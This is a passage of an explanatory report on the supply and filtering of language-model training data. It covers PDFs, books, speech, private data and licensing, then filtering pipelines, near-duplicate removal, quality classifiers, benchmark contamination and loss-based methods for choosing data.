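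The training set sizes that developers have disclosed are well below 300 trillion tokens. Meta gave the figure for Llama 2 in its 2023 paper on the model. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the figures for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives those for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. The figure for DeepSeek-V4 comes from the developer's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

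| Model | Training tokens before post-training (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 18 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 11.2 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | more than 32 |

The largest figure in the table roughly doubled in the two years between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4, or about 1.4 times a year. At 2.4 times a year, it would have reached about 90 trillion tokens. The exhaustion date depends heavily on the growth rate, because a developer starting from 32 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years at the faster rate and in more than six years at the slower one.

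Growth may have slowed because good text is getting scarce, or because developers now prefer smaller, cleaner datasets. It may also only appear slower, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their training sets.

Some published estimates of the stock are hard to reconcile with these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and describes models as approaching that limit. Several of the corpora above are already larger. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, extracted 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl alone. The 10 trillion figure must either use a stricter definition of quality or be out of date.

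### Text locked in PDFs

The Hugging Face team that built FineWeb decided by 2025 that it had effectively used up the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl. It turned to the archive's PDF files, which most builders of open corpora had ignored. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how the team recovered the text.

PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the crawl, but they tend to be long, dense documents such as reports, manuals and scientific papers. Many were incomplete because Common Crawl used to cut off files at 1 megabyte. In one 2023 crawl, this affected about a quarter of PDFs but only 2% of web pages. The team tried to download 303 million cut-off files again and got 137 million valid PDFs. Many of the other links were dead, especially the older ones.

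Extracting text from a PDF is harder than from a web page. A web page's code marks headings and paragraphs, while a PDF is a list of drawing instructions that place each character at a position on the page, so a program has to work out which characters form a column, a table or a footnote. Scanned documents contain only pictures of text and need optical character recognition (OCR), in which a model transcribes the text in the image.

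OCR gave the best results but was too expensive to run on every file. The team trained a small classifier to predict which files needed it, and sent about 370 million documents to an OCR model and about 920 million to a cheaper program. The cheaper program still took 1.4 seconds a page, about 300 times as long as the fastest alternative, but the team chose it because small models trained on its text were consistently better than those trained on text from the other extraction programs tested. When a page was blank or purely decorative, the OCR model sometimes produced several paragraphs of fluent prose that weren't in the document. The team searched for a telltale opening in this text and removed the pages that contained it.

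The finished corpus has about 3 trillion tokens, from 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025).

Hugging Face tested the new text by training models of 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens each, changing only the corpus. Models trained on PDFs alone did about as well as models trained on the filtered web text behind SmolLM3. Models trained on that web text mixed with the right proportion of PDFs did better than those trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC v2, the strongest competing corpus in the comparison. The best corpus combined web text with the most educational tenth of the PDFs.

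This is good evidence that a neglected source can improve a model at fixed compute. Each run used about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, 36 times as much as the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment but still very little by commercial standards. The size of the benefit is unclear because Hugging Face ranked the corpora instead of estimating a compute-equivalent gain. The tests also included questions about tables, which may have favored PDFs because they often contain tables.

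A run of 36 billion tokens uses only about 1% of FinePDFs, so the experiment shows that PDF text is better than the web text it replaced, but not how much an extra 3 trillion tokens would help a developer who has run out of data. Those 3 trillion tokens are only about a tenth of DeepSeek-V4's training set. The length of the documents may matter more, because developers need long documents to teach models to handle long inputs. The longest 5% of documents in FinePDFs have at least 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 in the other corpora.

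### Books and speech

Books seem an obvious source of good prose, and early open corpora relied on them. The Pile, a corpus many researchers used, included Books3, a set of books downloaded through file-sharing networks. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the Pile went offline after criticism of the copyrighted works in it.

The benefit of training on books is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues expected a model trained on books to outperform one trained on YouTube comments, but they also cite work in which carefully filtered web text outperformed hand-picked collections. In another experiment, models improved substantially when researchers raised the share of web text in the Pile to between 40% and 70%. Neither result isolates the effect of books, because the hand-picked part of the Pile contained many other things. Still, the results give little reason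 to think that new books would help much more than the same amount of well-filtered web text on the usual tests.

Speech recognition can turn lectures, podcasts and the soundtracks of videos into text. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 11,000 tokens an hour, so a billion hours of distinct speech would yield about 11 trillion tokens. That would be a large addition to any corpus in the table. But conversation is repetitive and transcription adds mistakes, so a model may well learn less from a token of speech than from a token of edited prose.

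### Languages other than English

About half of the web is in English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the internet tracker W3Techs of 49% for English, 6% for Spanish, 5% for Japanese and 1.3% for Chinese. Developers have used the non-English half sparingly. For example, only about 8% of Llama 3's training mix was multilingual text.

A larger share of text in other languages would increase the token count, and it clearly helps people who use those languages. That doesn't establish whether a page of Czech also improves a model's mathematics in English. Hugging Face compared PDFs with its own multilingual web corpus in several languages and found the PDFs better in all of them except Russian, but these results only concern quality within a language.

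The public web has relatively little Chinese text. If Chinese pages are of average length, they contain 1.3% of the web's 510 trillion tokens, or under 7 trillion before filtering. Much Chinese writing is in apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with outside developers.

### Private records and conversations

Far more text exists behind logins than on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold a similar number. Adding both to the public web would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, because demand in their forecast more than doubles each year.

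*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that the "private web" of email, health records, financial records and similar material is about a hundred times as large as the searchable web. This estimate includes whole databases, most of which are not prose, whereas the first counts text.

Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers could use much of this data. Training a model on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, because people wrote those messages without expecting it. Social media text is also probably lower in quality than web pages. Rival companies own the platforms, so no single developer is likely to have all of the data.

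The privacy problem could be serious, since even public data contains secrets. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a scan that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one Common Crawl archive from December 2024. A corpus of private messages would presumably contain far more.

Chatbot conversations are the private data that AI companies can get most easily. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion words a year, though users usually type much less than the models write. Unlike web pages, users' messages record what people want from a model and where they had to correct it. A company with many users therefore has data that its rivals can't scrape, but no one has publicly measured its value for training.

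Companies also hold specialist records that contain few tokens but cover subjects the web hardly describes. Epoch AI highlights scientific data such as the structures and interactions of biological molecules. Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The contest between large models enters its second half"), reports that Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, worked with the data company Snorkel AI on a model that finds patients with HER-2-positive cancer. Experts wrote eight rules for classifying records and refined them against 3,200 real records they had labelled by hand. The model identified HER-2 status with 93% accuracy, but without a score for a model built from public text, we can't tell how much the records contributed.

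### Video, sensors and robots

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its stock of video to 1,350 trillion. They concluded that this was not enough to prevent a data shortage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion for video. It adds that internet-connected sensors could produce 100,000 trillion tokens a year, about 200 times the estimated amount of text on the indexed web.

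Such totals are easy to misread because a token of video is worth less than a token of text. A single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and successive frames are nearly identical. Other recorded data, such as thermostat readings, won't teach a model to write software. There is some evidence that training on one kind of data can help a model learn from another. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues that found some synergy between text and several other kinds of data when a model trained on an equal mix of text and one other kind. But nobody has established a rate at which video can replace text in training.

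Companies have to record new data for robots because there was never a public archive of human movements to scrape. Text describes how to make coffee, but it doesn't record how a wrist moves. Mecka AI pays ordinary people to wear motion sensors and film themselves on their phones while they make coffee or repair equipment, then sells the processed data to makers of humanoid robots. Yao reports that investors recently valued the two-year-old company at $500 million. The valuation shows demand for the recordings, but not how much training on them improves a robot.

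### Permission to use the data

The estimates of the stock cover publicly visible text, whether or not a developer may lawfully train on it. If developers needed permission for every document, the usable supply would be much smaller.

The Common Pile, the successor to the Pile, contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. At 4 bytes a token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, roughly a sixteenth of DeepSeek-V4's training set. Other collections with similar aims include Common Corpus and Harvard's Institutional Books, but Hugging Face describes both as smaller than the corpora built from Common Crawl.

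American courts have not always required developers to get permission to train on copyrighted work. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, the court ruled that training on copyrighted books may be fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that obtaining the copies unlawfully is still infringement. Anthropic later settled with the authors. By that reasoning, a developer that buys and scans books has a much stronger legal position than one that downloads pirated copies, even if the resulting training text is identical. Other suits concern code and image generators, so the law could still change in either direction.

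*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed letting companies train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. The usual objection to requiring consent is that a strict rule in one country would favor developers in countries with looser copyright law.

Website owners can act without waiting for the courts. They can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, forbid AI training in their terms of use or put their pages behind a login. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, but a login is a real barrier. These measures limit future collection but don't affect existing copies, so they hurt new developers more than established ones. Stanford HAI reports that the volume of openly available training data is falling and that companies are turning to private sources in response. In May 2025 the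 New York Times agreed to let Amazon train on its articles, and by mid-2025 Meta was reportedly talking to other news organizations.

A licence mostly gives developers better, fresher and legally safer material, because no newspaper has enough text to add much to the total supply. Paying people to write enough to make a difference would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers do pay experts to write training material, but for its content rather than its volume.

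### China's national datasets

China's government is treating the supply of data as industrial policy. In June 2026 its National Data Administration published a draft plan to expand the production, sharing and sale of training data. Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, reports that the agency wants validated datasets by 2028 for sectors including scientific research, manufacturing, energy, finance and healthcare, and for robots and self-driving vehicles. The plan covers images, audio and video as well as text and code. In October the state-assets commission announced the founding of a National Data Group, according to a headline in *Science and Technology Daily*.

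Factory logs, hospital records and power-grid measurements aren't on the web, so crawlers can't collect them, but a government programme could set common formats and persuade the owners to share the data. Writers and publishers may be harder to persuade. Stan reports that Chinese publishers have begun adding bans on AI training to their works.

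## How is raw web text filtered, and how much does it help?

A developer that can't find new text can still make better use of the text it has. Most of a web crawl is copies, broken pages and advertising, and the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment differed largely in how well their makers removed this material. The main filtering steps are similar across developers, though their order varies.

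### From web page to plain text

Suppose a crawler saves a web page about pruning apple trees. The file contains the advice, but also a menu, a cookie notice, links to other articles and advertisements, all wrapped in HTML. An extraction program has to find the article and discard the rest.

The choice of text extractor measurably affects the trained model's performance. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a filtering pipeline for English web text, compared three extractors on the same 10,000 crawl files by training a model of 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens from each. Trafilatura, the most selective, produced 35.5 billion English tokens, and the model trained on its output averaged 43.3% on a set of benchmarks. Resiliparse produced 54.6 billion tokens in a seventh of the time, but its model averaged only 40.9%. The third extractor, Apex, is faster still, and its model averaged 41.2%.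 The FLUX pipeline uses Apex and leaves more of the cleaning to later steps.

Next, a small classifier estimates the page's language from its words and letter sequences. FLUX puts a page in its English corpus if the classifier rates it at least 65% likely to be in English, and sends other pages to a multilingual collection. The pipeline also checks the page's address against a list of adult sites.

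The filter then checks the page against rules about features that are easy to count, such as its length, repeated lines, unclosed brackets and the share of common words like "the" and "of". The apple-tree article would pass, but a page containing only product codes would fail because it has almost no common words.

Many pipelines reject a whole page when it breaks a rule, which also discards good text on untidy pages. FLUX deletes bad lines where it can, and rejects the page at that step only if the deletions remove more than 5% of its text. With just the address and language checks, its test crawl yielded 42.4 billion tokens after deduplication, and a 530-million-parameter model trained on them scored 41.8%. Standard whole-page rules raised the score to 44.2% but cut the corpus to 23.4 billion tokens. FLUX's combination of page and line rules kept 27.2 billion tokens and raised the score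 to 45.5%.

Developers used to set such rules mostly by judgement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a way to choose them by measurement. A large model graded thousands of sample pages in each subject area from 0 to 4, and the team calculated for each candidate rule

efficiency = (average grade after the rule − average grade before) ÷ share of tokens removed.

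A rule that raises the average grade from 1.5 to 1.7 by removing a fifth of the tokens has an efficiency of 1. Deleting pages at random has an expected efficiency of 0. The team looked at what each leading rule would remove, applied one, and recalculated the efficiencies on the remaining pages. They repeated this until no rule improved the grade enough to justify the text it would remove.

### Removing near-duplicates

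Other sites may have copied the pruning article. Exact copies are easy to find because a hash function turns identical texts into identical short codes. Reflection started with 245 billion pages and had 97 billion left after extraction and the removal of exact copies.

A copy with a new headline or a different date produces a completely different code. Comparing every pair among 97 billion documents would take about 5 × 10^21 comparisons, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash:

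1. Break each document into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. If each has 700 sequences and they share 600, then s = 600/800 = 0.75.
2. Use a hash function to turn every sequence into an effectively random number, and record only the smallest number for each document. The sequence with the smallest number is equally likely to be any of the 800, and the two documents get the same minimum only if they share it. They therefore match with probability s.
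3. Repeat this with other hash functions, and divide the results into b bands of r numbers each.
4. Treat two documents as likely duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one band.

The numbers in a given band all agree with probability s^r. The chance that no band agrees is (1 − s^r)^b, so the probability of finding the pair is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 14 bands of 8 hashes, two documents with a similarity of 0.75 have about a 10% chance of matching in any one band and about a 77% chance of matching in at least one. The chance of at least one match falls to 5% at a similarity of 0.5 and is above 99.9% at 0.9. More hashes in each band make the test stricter, and more bands make it more lenient. The computer only looks up documents with the same numbers in a band, so it never compares most pairs.

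Some matches are still false, so Reflection checks most of them by counting the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. It then keeps the version from the better source. This step removed 53% of the remaining tokens.

Deduplication also helps when a developer has more text than it needs, because a training run of fixed length then includes less repeated text. *FLUX* used a different deduplication method, which works on paragraphs as well as whole documents. This raised the small model's score from 42.4% to 45.5%, a larger gain than the rules or the quality classifier produced.

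### How a quality classifier works

A large language model can often tell a clear explanation from fluent nonsense, which rules can't do, but running one on every page would cost too much. Developers therefore train a small classifier on a limited number of examples and use it to score the whole crawl.

Two corpora from 2024 established the main ways of getting examples to train a quality classifier. DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) took its examples from high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of model-written instructions and answers. Its classifier learned to tell these from ordinary web text. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large model grade a sample of pages on their value for school teaching, then trained a smaller model to predict the grades.

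Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the method with positive examples in its simplest form. An existing model converts each document into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content. A classifier then learns from equal numbers of documents from the "good" set and the crawl, and gives every document x a score between 0 and 1. For an ideal classifier, this score would be

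s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of x in the two collections. A text three times as probable in the good set as on the web gets 0.75. To set the cutoff, the developer scores a sample of the crawl and finds the score that only the desired share of documents exceeds.

The score is useful for ranking pages, but not as an absolute measure of quality. DCLM's cutoff is 0.018, so a page can pass even if its score implies a very low probability that it belongs with the positive examples. A developer can choose the cutoff by training small models on the text kept at several cutoffs.

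DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a simple program that classifies text by its words and short word sequences. In one test, a fastText classifier scored 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes, while a 110-million-parameter neural network took 21.5 hours.

Later pipelines kept this basic design but changed the examples or how they use the scores. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC sorts pages into several quality levels and exempts the best pages from the rules, so that a good article isn't rejected for odd formatting. *MiniCPM4* (2025), from the team that built Ultra-FineWeb, builds on the idea that text which improves a model in training should also make good positive examples. The team tested many candidates and chose a mixture that includes textbook-style pages, instruction data and web pages that a large model graded highly. Some developers also have a model rewrite rejected pages instead of discarding them.

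Reflection's figures show how much text a modern pipeline removes. The table is in trillions of tokens and excludes pages in other languages. Reflection removed near-duplicates before applying the rules.

| After this step | General English pages | Maths, code and science pages |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and removal of exact copies | 100.8 | 10.2 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 47.0 | 5.7 |
| Rules | 14.9 | 4.6 |
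| Quality classifiers | 6.7 | 3.1 |

Under 7% of the general English text survived, compared with 30% of the technical text.

### Comparing filters fairly

To compare two filters fairly, researchers train a model on each filtered corpus with the same recipe and number of tokens. Even then, a small experiment can make the stricter filter look better than it is at full scale, because the experiment ends before using up the filtered text, which a full-size run would have to repeat.

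Reflection corrects for this by shrinking the corpus along with the run. If the final model will train on a source twice, each small model gets a portion of that source small enough to train on twice as well. The company tests every change on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token). It then calculates the compute-equivalent gain from the loss instead of from benchmark scores. Reflection ignores differences smaller than 5%, which could come from random variation.

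In this test, sorting English pages with Reflection's classifier instead of DCLM's gave a gain of 1.35 on general web text. Showing the model the best pages more often, instead of sampling equally from all the pages kept, added about 10%. These results depend on the held-out text used to measure the loss. If Reflection favoured clean, well-written pages when it assembled that text, its classifier had an advantage over DCLM's.

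*TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens and found that its filter did significantly better than random selection on eight common tasks. The filter also did better than FineWeb-Edu's method, but the paper calls that comparison inconclusive because the two filters differed both in method and in which large model had graded the pages.

### Gains from FineWeb to FLUX

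*FLUX* compares its corpus with FineWeb and DCLM under equal conditions. Each model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens. The table also shows how many tokens each pipeline extracted from the same December 2025 crawl.

| Pipeline | Tokens kept from one crawl (billions) | MMLU | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 170 | 29.9% | 48.8% |
| DCLM | 40 | 32.0% | 50.5% |
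| FLUX | 50 | 32.1% | 51.9% |

DCLM kept less than a quarter as much text as FineWeb and scored 1.7 points higher. Its classifier probably accounts for most of the difference in score. When *FLUX* left out the classifier and trained smaller models, DCLM's pipeline scored 44.4% and FineWeb's scored 44.3%. FineWeb-Edu, which adds a classifier to FineWeb, is stricter than DCLM, since filters of its type often keep less than 10% of the text.

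FLUX reached DCLM's final score after 39 billion tokens instead of 60 billion, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. Patel and Han measured an average gain from data of 1.51 a year, which would compound to about 2.3 over the two years between DCLM and FLUX. The two experiments used different benchmarks and model sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that filtering has improved faster since 2024.

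MMLU questions have four answer choices, so guessing gives 25%, and all three models score only a little above that. FLUX's lead over DCLM on MMLU is about 20 questions out of 14,000. Its lead in average score is larger, but its filtering was guided toward text that suits these tests.

FLUX accepts a page if either of two classifiers gives it a high enough score. One is DCLM's. To train the other, the developers compared a million web documents with the training questions from the nine benchmarks they used for evaluation, and took the most similar tenth as positive examples. This favored pages similar to the tests, although the developers didn't train on the test questions. Without its classifiers, FLUX beat FineWeb by only half a point with one-billion-parameter models, and led on five of the nine benchmarks.

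Some modern corpora lack an equally direct comparison. Patel and Han's twelvefold gain was for the whole of Ultra-FineWeb, and Hugging Face's PDF tests included a whole version of Nemotron-CC, so neither result separates the classifier's effect from that of everything else that went into the corpus.

### Tests by model developers

Companies that train large models have run similar comparisons at larger scale. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, describes tests in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. It trained every version on the same number of tokens. Six small classifiers sorted web pages into five quality levels. StepFun reports that dropping the lowest two levels "substantially improves token efficiency" but gives no figure for the gain.

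When filtering computer code, StepFun counted how many rules each file broke and got the best overall results by keeping files with up to six violations. Keeping only files with no violations removed too much variety, and keeping every file left too much noise.

StepFun also argues that testing on very small models is misleading. Such models can't memorize rare facts or handle complicated reasoning, so they gain less from varied text than a large model would, and the results favor repeating a narrow set of documents. This is a reason for caution about gains measured with models of 350 or 530 million parameters.

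The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Upstage, a Korean company, cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion. To compare the new data recipe with the one for its previous model, Upstage trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each. The new recipe gave higher scores in every group of benchmarks, by about 22 points on coding in English, 20 on mathematics in Korean and 15 on mathematics in English.

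These gains are much larger than FLUX's, but they don't come from filtering alone. Upstage also changed the mixture, so that 60% of the text is synthetic, and mathematics and code each make up at least 15%. The experiment is good evidence that changing the data can greatly improve a model at fixed compute, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from discarding poor pages.

In experiments on PDFs, Reflection tried to separate the value of cleaner text from the value of more text. Cleaning the PDFs better produced gains comparable to those from adding more of them, and the benefits were largest in mathematics and science.

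Stricter filtering may stop being worthwhile as training runs grow. In Reflection's tests, the optimal share of web text to keep rose with scale, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to loosely filtered text.

### What classifiers select

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the common assumption among developers that a quality classifier works by finding web pages similar to its positive examples. If that is right, a model trained on the selected pages should become better at predicting those examples. The tests used models of 350 million parameters, several sets of positive examples and increasingly strict cutoffs.

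As selection became stricter, the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally improved, but their loss on the positive examples usually fell and then rose. With two of the example sets, models trained on the most strictly selected pages predicted the examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

The formula for the score explains how this can happen. Suppose one kind of text makes up 2% of the positive examples and 1% of the web, while another makes up 1% of the examples and 0.1% of the web. The classifier ranks the second kind far higher, even though it makes up less of the examples, because it is ten times as common among them as on the web, while the first kind is only twice as common. The classifier therefore selects pages that resemble the positive examples and differ from ordinary web text.

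Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of positive examples into ten groups by the classifier's score, and the highest-scoring groups were the closest to ARC-Easy in content. The classifier had in effect selected the examples from its own set that suited the test. Using ARC-Easy's questions as the positive examples worked best, but this was again measured on ARC-Easy.

They conclude that these scores capture something closer to style or subject than to general quality. In a separate experiment, they mixed clean documents with damaged ones. Training on cleaner text helped a model even on damaged text, because clean text is easier to learn from. Training on pages with higher classifier scores had no such general advantage.

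A test by Reflection also suggests that "quality" means different things in different pipelines. Reflection assembled a small set of pages that people had labelled good or bad, deliberately including hard cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. DCLM's classifier scored a random good page above a random bad one 65% of the time, FineWeb-Edu's 52%, and Reflection's own 91%, where guessing would give 50%. The hard cases reflect Reflection's idea of quality, so the result doesn't prove that its classifier is best for every purpose.

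*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of open French and English models, used a broader definition of quality. It trained its classifier on grades for accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general reader. The models did worse than leading models on standard benchmarks, especially on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The paper lists possible causes besides the filtering, including the training code and the way the data was mixed, but suggests they mattered less.

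The benchmark gains from classifiers are still real, but they may be much smaller on tasks that the classifier's examples don't resemble.

### Rare knowledge and unusual language

Filtering rules designed for ordinary prose can discard the pages that are hardest to replace. A page of equations has few common words, and a page of code is full of brackets and short lines. Reflection tested the standard rules, which date back to Gopher's web corpus, on the mathematics, code and science pages in its finished corpus. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in total.

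This measures how much text the rules would remove, not how much worse a model would be without that text. Reflection considered the loss serious enough to separate technical pages before filtering and to give each subject its own rules. StepFun also tries to protect variety by thinning out large groups of similar pages, and Upstage does so by recording how rare each source and type of text is.

Filtering could also remove a disproportionate amount of dialect and informal writing. A language classifier may give a page in a dialect a lower probability of being English, and a quality classifier trained on tidy explanations may give it a low score. The nine benchmarks in the FLUX comparison are all in standard English, so a model could lose much of its ability with other varieties without any change in its score. The size of this effect in current pipelines is uncertain.

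An off-the-shelf classifier isn't always worth using for languages other than English. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a 41-billion-token corpus built from a Portuguese web archive. The project tried using an existing classifier to let good pages skip the rule-based filters, but went back to rules alone. Those rules reduced 1.7 billion extracted documents to 731 million.

### Test questions in filtered text

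People post benchmark questions online, often with answers, and a crawler may collect them. Training a model on these questions is called contamination, and it can make the model's score overstate its ability.

Quality filters can make contamination worse. *Gaperon* mixed 35 questions from three benchmarks into 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked everything with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make such questions about 20 times as common in the corpus as in the crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high. Gaperon's own classifier did not, probably because its grading instructions didn't favour lessons or question-and-answer pages.

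The classifiers that ranked test questions highest generally also produced the best benchmark results for a given amount of training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from more instructive text and how much from test questions in the training data.

Real corpora show a similar pattern. The researchers searched for MMLU questions in the training data of two models from the Allen Institute for AI. They found 1% of the questions in OLMo-1's data and 24% in OLMo-2's, which included text filtered with DCLM's classifier. OLMo-2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions they found in its data than on the rest.

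However, the search matched only the wording of the question, so it counted generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as leaks. Other companies' models also scored higher on the same questions, by 8.4 points for Llama 3.1. The questions may have been in those models' training data too, or they may be easier.

The Gaperon team deliberately contaminated the last stage of training for a model of 8 billion parameters with test questions. The model matched the average score of Qwen2, an Alibaba model of similar size, only when about 16% of the training mixture was benchmark material. An accidental leak would be far smaller, so it is unlikely to explain a large lead by itself, although leaks early in training may have a stronger effect. The contaminated model also improved by up to 17 points on a medical test that wasn't in the mixture, so a good score on a new benchmark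 doesn't prove that a model's training data was clean.

Developers try to remove leaked test questions by searching training documents for word sequences that also appear in the tests. Reflection deletes a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. Because the threshold is a share of the test item, this method can catch a single question inside a long page. The FLUX developers searched 62 million documents and found only 243 that overlapped with their benchmarks, though these contained material from 322 MMLU questions.

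Such searches work best on exact or nearly exact copies and can miss a reworded question. They aren't meant to remove ordinary pages that resemble a test in subject and style. HellaSwag is a difficult case because many of its passages come from WikiHow, an instruction site whose articles are common in web crawls. Several strong models score about 11 to 15 points higher on those passages than on the rest of the test. A developer could delete every WikiHow article to be safe, but would lose a large collection of clear practical instructions.

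## Can a model learn which data to train on, and does the advantage last?

A quality classifier scores pages without measuring whether training on them improves a model. Other methods choose data by its measured or estimated effect on a model. These methods need a target set, meaning the data or tasks the finished model should do well on, and their success depends heavily on which target the developer picks.

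### Influence estimates

The most direct way to measure how much a training example helps is to train one model with it and one without it, then compare their losses on the target set. Doing this for every page in a web crawl would take billions of training runs, so researchers estimate the difference with calculus.

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training on an example z moves the parameters a small step of size η against the gradient of z's loss. The loss on the target set then changes by approximately

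−η (g_target · g_z),

where g_target and g_z are the gradients of the two losses, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, g_target is (2, 1) and η is 0.01. An example with gradient (1, 1) lowers the target loss by 0.03, while one with gradient (−1, 1) raises it by 0.01.

This formula covers a single training step. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate how giving z slightly more weight during training would affect the fully trained model. The estimate is proportional to −g_target · H⁻¹g_z, where H is the table of second derivatives of the training loss. H accounts for the other examples, which pull the parameters back when z moves them. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

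In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) compared several such scores on ImageNet. One of the best was memorization, which measures how much training on an example raises the chance that the model labels it correctly. They considered the computation it required prohibitive, so they developed a substitute that needs much less. It groups similar pictures and keeps those farthest from the centre of their group. The substitute did about as well as memorization as long as at least 70% to 80% of the pictures were kept.

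Scoring examples one at a time also ignores how they interact. Two copies of a good page would both score highly, although the second adds little once the model has learned from the first. Some methods, including DoGE (2024), avoid part of this problem by estimating the influence of a whole domain, such as code or books, and adjusting its share of the training data.

### Excess loss against a reference model

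A high loss doesn't make a piece of text worth learning. A random serial number has a high loss however long the model trains. To find text that is both learnable and not yet learned, researchers compare the model in training with a reference model that has already learned from good data:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

If the losses on a token are 3.0 and 0.5, the excess is 2.5 and the token is worth training on. Both losses might be 2.3 for a random digit or 0.1 for an obvious next word, and in either case the excess is zero.

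Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied this test to individual tokens in *Rho-1*. They had first tracked token losses during ordinary training on mathematical web pages. The loss fell clearly for only 26% of tokens, stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. They then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of good mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, and used that model to score 15 billion tokens of web pages. The main model learned only from the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch.

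TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics tests when trained on 60% of the tokens, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, training on 70% of the tokens raised the score from 55.8% to 66.2%. These gains are large, but training on 60% of the tokens doesn't cut the compute to 60%, because the model still has to read the skipped tokens as context. *ssToken* (2025), which adapts token selection to fine-tuning, describes a need for more practical and flexible versions.

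Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to set the shares of whole domains. They looked for shares that would protect a model against its worst domain:

min over θ, max over α of Σ α_i × (average excess loss in domain i),

where θ stands for the parameters of a small proxy model and α_i for the share of domain i. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
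2. Train a proxy model of the same size. At each step, multiply every domain's share by e raised to its excess loss, then rescale the shares to add up to 1.
3. Average the shares over the whole run.
4. Train the large model on that average mixture.

If code and web text each start at 50% and have excess losses of 0.6 and 0.2, one update changes their shares to 60% and 40%.

Xie and colleagues used two models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture of data from the Pile for training a model with 8 billion. This raised the share of general web text in the mixture from 11% to 61%. The large model took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that training on the original mixture reached in 200,000, and its final accuracy was 6.5 points higher. Training the two small models took 8% of the large model's compute. Including this compute, the compute-equivalent gain was about 2.2.

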